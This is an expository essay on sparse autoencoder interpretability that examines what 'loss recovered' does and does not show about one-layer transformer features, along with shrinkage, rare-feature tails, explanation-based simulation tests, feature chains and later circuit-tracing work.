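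Splitting can still lead researchers to facts that they can check without the dictionary. For example, the tokeniser joins neighbouring digits, and some base64 in the Pile encodes plain text. Researchers can test whether the transformer uses these facts by comparing its predictions after a single base64 digit with those after a letter, or its predictions inside encoded text with those inside encoded images. The results would not depend on whether A/1/2364 and A/1/1544 are true features.

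## How much of the model's behaviour the features account for

Every feature in A/1 could be easy to interpret, and the features could still capture only a small part of what the MLP layer does. Bricken and colleagues say that how much the features capture is the question they are least able to answer. Their evidence comes mainly from loss recovered, which compares how well the model predicts text with and without the dictionary standing in for the layer.

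### Loss recovered

The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. The team compared the average loss of the intact model, the model with its MLP activations set to zero, and the model with those activations replaced by the dictionary's reconstruction.

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − intact loss)

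Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intact model has a loss of 3.0, zeroing the MLP activations raises it to 4.0, and replacing them with their reconstruction gives 3.21. The MLP layer then lowers the loss by 1.0, and the reconstruction keeps 0.79 of that reduction, or 79 per cent.

A/1 recovers 79 per cent, and A/5, with 32 times as many features, recovers 94.5 per cent. Bricken and colleagues say that either more features or a weaker L1 penalty raises the figure. Both dictionaries belong to a series with the same L1 coefficient, λ = 0.004, so the whole difference between the two figures should come from the size of the dictionary.

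### Why neither figure is a share of behaviour understood

Setting the activations to zero is a poor baseline. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so nearly every neuron has a positive average, and the rest of the model learned to work with those averages. Zeroing removes them along with everything that varies from token to token. The autoencoder can restore a constant through its offset b even when no feature fires, so part of its score may not come from the features. Suppose that, in the example, replacing the activations with their average gave a loss of 3.6. Against that baseline, the same reconstruction would recover 0.39 out of 0.6, or 65 per cent. Bricken and colleagues also think that zeroing may be an especially bad baseline, and they treat the percentage measured against it as an overestimate.

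They also report reaching similarly high percentages in informal experiments (data not shown) by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP. Much of the layer's benefit therefore seems easy to obtain. A dictionary could recover 79 per cent of the loss by capturing the common, simple things the 512 neurons do while missing most of the rest.

The damage can also be expressed as lost training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, replaced one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. The model's loss rose to about that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on a quarter of the data. Inserting a sparse autoencoder into the residual stream raised the loss further, to about that of a checkpoint trained on a tenth of the data. Bricken and colleagues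 give no such figure for A/1, but a high percentage of loss recovered could easily correspond to a large amount of lost training.

The measure also covers only the MLP layer. Huben's parameter count implies a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and a model that guessed evenly among them would have a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8. With the invented losses above, the intact model's loss is 7.8 lower, and only 1.0 of that improvement disappears without the MLP. The remaining 6.8 comes from the attention block and the direct path from each token to the output. Bricken and colleagues did not decompose attention. They thought similar methods might find useful structure there but knew of no clear example. This gap affects the features too, because they can depend on earlier tokens only through what the attention block adds to the residual stream, and the dictionary does not describe how attention produces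 that.

A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well without having interpretable parts. The 512 neurons are a dictionary that recovers 100 per cent of the loss, but most of them made no sense to the annotator. Loss recovered therefore means little unless we also know how many features are active at a time, and the team plotted the two together when choosing settings.

We also can't multiply 79 per cent by the share of interpretable features to get the share of behaviour understood. If a tenth of the features were uninterpretable, they could account for almost none of the recovered loss or for half of it, depending on how often and how strongly they fire. A feature with a clear meaning at high activations can also fire weakly on unrelated text and contribute to the reconstruction there. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge both points. They still think the 79 per cent measures something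 real, because ablating or pinning individual features changes the model's predictions in ways that fit their interpretations.

### The long tail

Their biggest reservation about the percentage is that the remaining loss may be spread over many rare features, so each further gain would take more features than the last.

A/1 and A/5 give a rough idea of how many features it might take to recover the rest. The dictionary grows by a factor of 32, while the missing share falls from 21 to 5.5 per cent, so each doubling cuts the missing share by about 24 per cent on average. If the same rate continued, recovering 99 per cent would take about 11 million features, or more than 20,000 for each neuron. Two points cannot establish a curve, so this is only an illustration. Some of the added features will also come from feature splitting, which can improve the reconstruction without adding anything the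 smaller dictionary lacked.

Rare features contribute little to the average loss even when they have a large effect on the tokens where they fire. Suppose a missing feature would fire on one token in a million, and its absence raises the loss by 5 on that token. The average loss then rises by 0.000005, which is 0.0005 per cent of the MLP layer's contribution in the earlier example. It would take 42,000 such features to make up the 21 per cent that A/1 does not recover. Enumerative safety requires a complete list of features, but a particular rare feature could be missing without noticeably changing the average loss.

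The tail persisted when Anthropic moved to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the model's middle layer. They found that a dictionary has to be larger to contain features for rarer concepts. Roughly 2, 35 and 65 per cent of the features in the three dictionaries were dead, so the largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features.

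The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Unlike loss recovered, this measure counts all variation, whether or not it affects the model's predictions. Templeton and colleagues call their set of features incomplete and say they lack rigorous methods for testing whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

### Errors that follow a pattern

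The errors in a dictionary's reconstruction are systematic. If A/1 had no feature for some language, for example, its reconstruction would be wrong in much the same way on every passage in that language. An average of 79 per cent could mean that the reconstruction preserves 79 per cent of the layer's benefit everywhere, or that it preserves all of the benefit on most text and almost none on the rest.

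The L1 penalty causes a systematic error called shrinkage, in which feature activations come out too low. In the earlier two-neuron example, the penalty made the best activation 5 − λ instead of 5. With 512 neurons, and with the reconstruction error averaged over all of them, the same calculation gives a shortfall of 256λ when a single feature is active, or about 1.0 for λ = 0.004. A feature whose activation should be 6 would come out at 5, and one whose activation should be below 1 would come out at 0. If a feature has a logit weight of 0.5 for some token, a shortfall of 1.0 lowers that token's odds by about 40 per cent. The actual shrinkage in A/1 may differ, because the encoder only approximates the best activations.

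Researchers at Anthropic came to believe that shrinkage was at least partly why their autoencoders recovered less of the loss than they had hoped. Some of the 21 per cent that A/1 does not recover may therefore come from features that the dictionary contains but reproduces too weakly. To that extent, the 79 per cent could understate how much of the layer's behaviour the features represent.

To reduce shrinkage, the Anthropic team tried replacing the L1 penalty on an activation f with

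(A/B) × tanh(Bf)

where A and B are constants. The slope of this penalty is close to A for weak activations and close to zero for strong ones. With B = 1, the slope is 99 per cent of A at an activation of 0.1 and less than 0.02 per cent of A at 5. The penalty still discourages a feature from firing in doubtful cases, but it hardly shrinks strong activations.

The new autoencoders recovered more of the loss for the same number of active features, often by a wide margin, but their features were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to a larger number of features that fire very often, some on more than 10 per cent of tokens, and could not correct it despite considerable effort. The result is strong evidence against treating loss recovered as a measure of understanding, since the change in training improved loss recovered while making the features harder to interpret. The team set the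 method aside and pointed to work by Wright and Sharkey, who suggested fixing shrinkage by training some of the autoencoder's parameters further without a sparsity penalty.

Shi and colleagues call the part of the activations that dictionaries fail to explain "dark matter", and they discuss it together with the error that accumulates when researchers replace several layers. In a one-layer model, the reconstruction error passes almost directly to the output, whereas in a deep model each replaced layer receives an input that earlier replacements have distorted. Paulo and Belrose replaced only one layer of Pythia-160M, partly because they expected the accumulated error from rewriting every feed-forward layer to make the model unusable.

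### Putting explanations in place of activations

Bricken and colleagues proposed a test that is stricter than loss recovered and amounts to ablation scoring for the whole dictionary at once. A language model would predict each feature's activity from its explanation. They would then combine the dictionary's directions in the predicted amounts and run the rest of the transformer on the result. Any activity that the explanations did not cover would count as lost.

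They estimated that simulating 100,000 features over a single context of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices. This requires about 410 million predictions, one for every feature at every token, at 3 to 6 cents per thousand. Simulating the 3,636 live features of A/1 would cost about $450 to $900 per context at the same prices, and a reliable average would need many contexts.

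They also suggested working with one feature at a time, by measuring how much the feature contributes to the loss and then how much of that contribution its explanation preserves. They saw significant conceptual problems with this, including that contributions need not add up. If two features both promote a full stop after "pone", removing either might barely affect the loss, while removing both would increase it substantially.

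Researchers have since run at least two reduced versions of the full test. Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by using N2G, which describes a feature with patterns of tokens that a program can match, instead of English sentences. They multiplied each pattern's prediction s by a constant chosen to fit the true activation a as closely as possible:

constant = E[sa] / E[s²]

where E means the average over many tokens. Suppose a pattern predicts an activation of 4 on ten tokens, but the feature has that activation on only five of them and is silent on the others. The constant is then (5 × 16) / (10 × 16), or 0.5, and the simulation gives the feature an activation of 2 on all ten tokens. An unreliable explanation therefore leads to a weaker feature. With this method, Gao and colleagues could explain more of GPT-2 small than a model of which token tends to follow which. Larger and sparser dictionaries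 gave better results.

Paulo and Belrose ran the test with explanations in English, and the result was poor. They trained a transcoder on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. It has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on each token. An automated pipeline wrote an explanation for each feature. Llama 3 8B was given the explanation and a passage, and predicted on a scale from 0 to 10 how strongly the feature should fire on the last token. Covering every feature on 10,000 passages took 327 million predictions.

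The raw predictions were far too high, so the researchers rescaled them to match the typical distribution of each feature's true activations and kept the 32 strongest. Even then, the model's loss was about the same as when they replaced the layer's output with zeros, and it matched the loss of a Pythia checkpoint trained on 10 to 15 per cent of the data. They got similar results with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream.

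The explanations failed mainly because they produced too many false alarms. Only 32 features should be active on a token, but a predictor that is right about 99 per cent of the inactive features still marks more than 300 as active. The actual predictor was right about 80 per cent of the time, which means roughly 6,500 false alarms per token. Rescaling sets many of these to zero, but it also removes many correct predictions. The result is sensitive to this step. When Paulo and Belrose calibrated the predictions against their empirical distribution, the rewritten model did better than the zeroed one. They expected that ten times as many passages would bring the ordinary procedure close to this, but could not afford to test it.

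For this purpose, the importance scores that Bricken and colleagues rejected for A/1 are a better guide than the scores they preferred. A/1 has 3,636 live features, so a predictor that was 99 per cent accurate on the inactive ones would still wrongly mark about 36 of them as active on every token. Paulo and Belrose worked with a different model, a weaker predictor and short explanations, so A/1 might do better than their transcoder. Nobody appears to have published the test for A/1.

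A newer approach describes each activation vector in words instead of using a dictionary. In a natural language autoencoder, one network writes the description and another learns to rebuild the vector from it. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that standard training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour, but also adds more details that the context does not support.

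*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 40 conversations to test how well such explanations distinguish true accounts from false ones. The true account of an activation beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent accounts with one, two or four claims falsified only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to rebuild the activation. This limitation would be a smaller problem for the test that Bricken and colleagues proposed, because their predictor reads the explanation as ordinary English and has not been trained to decode it. Some of the problem would remain, though, because a false detail about rare words would hardly change the loss.

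### Chains of features

Even a perfect score on these tests would show only that the list of features is good enough to run the model, not how the features work together. Bricken and colleagues begin to explain this by describing chains in which one feature makes a token more likely, and that token then activates another feature. They compare these chains to finite state automata, machines with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them.

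The simplest chain has one feature, which fires on base64 strings. It promotes tokens such as "Qg" and "zA", which are plausible continuations of the string and activate it again. Two features together produce variable names in capitals such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, with A/0/207 firing on the words and A/0/358 on the underscores between them. A similar pair produces scripts whose characters take two tokens. In Tamil, for example, the first token roughly identifies the script and the second identifies the character, so the model alternates between a feature for each token.

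Four features from A/0 describe simple HTML, the language of web pages:

| Feature | Fires on | Makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| A/0/20 | The opening of a tag | Tag names |
| A/0/0 | Tag names | The end of the tag |
| A/0/30 | The end of a tag | White space |
| A/0/494 | White space | The opening of a new tag |

Each pass through this loop produces another tag on a new line. The memorised warranty disclaimer from open-source licences in A/4 is the same kind of chain.

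These chains differ from circuits, whose parts are connected inside the network. Each feature was trained only to predict the next token, not to work together with other features. The features follow one another because the tokens they predict follow one another in the Pile. Bricken and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on text it has generated itself, might produce features that are adapted to work together in this way.

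A chain explains more than a list of its parts because it makes testable predictions. If the HTML account is right, ablating A/0/0 should make the model worse at ending HTML tags. Bricken and colleagues do not report how much of the model's performance on HTML the four features account for, though they could have measured this by computing the loss recovered on web pages with only those features switched on.

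The account also omits some obvious cases. After a tag name, the model may produce "href", which begins a link, and the loop has no state for what comes next. Bricken and colleagues point out that the same behaviour would look much more complicated in A/1. The simple picture therefore comes from using the smallest dictionary, which should recover less of the loss than A/1 if, as the team reports, adding features reduces the error. A fixed loop also cannot explain how a model closes the right tag, because that requires the names of the tags that are still open. In a one-layer transformer, that information can reach the MLP layer only through attention.

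The licence chain has the opposite limitation, since it may account for nearly every token of one passage but doesn't explain the model's behaviour on any other text. A description of the model made up of thousands of such chains would be accurate but would read like a list of memorised phrases.

### Other ways of taking a network apart

After the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Olah wrote in a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread that there had been great progress on superposition. He also listed five further hurdles before researchers could hope to understand a network mechanistically.

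Anthropic's later work on circuits goes further than the 2023 chains by tracing connections between features inside the model. *Circuit Tracing Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models* describes a "replacement model" built from cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of every later MLP layer. Replacing all the model's MLP layers with these features gives the same output as the original in about half of cases. In the other half, the researchers are studying a model whose output differs from that of the model they want to explain. This test is more demanding than measuring the loss recovered in one layer, because the errors of many layers add up.

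*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) questions whether researchers need a learned dictionary to find circuits. It compares circuits built from MLP activations, the quantities that A/1 decomposes, with circuits built from MLP outputs. Averaged over four tasks, the activation circuits were about 100 times smaller than output circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour comparably well. Using activations closed much of the gap between raw neurons and sparse autoencoders. The proposed reason is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons natural units of the computation.

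This is consistent with the 2023 finding that neurons are polysemantic. A neuron that responds to citations, Korean and HTTP requests can still have a clear role in a circuit for a task where only one of those inputs occurs. However, the result covers only a few chosen behaviours, and small circuits for these do not explain the whole model. The method also treats the attention pattern as fixed when it traces a circuit, so, as with A/1, it does not explain why the model attends to particular earlier tokens.

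Parameter decomposition, one of the four families of methods in the survey by Shi and colleagues, splits the trained weights into components. A dictionary for activations shows which directions the network uses on a given text, but the weights determine how the network computes them. For A/1, a parameter decomposition would have to explain how the 512 neurons compute a feature such as the Arabic one from the residual stream. The autoencoder's encoder detects that feature using its own rule.
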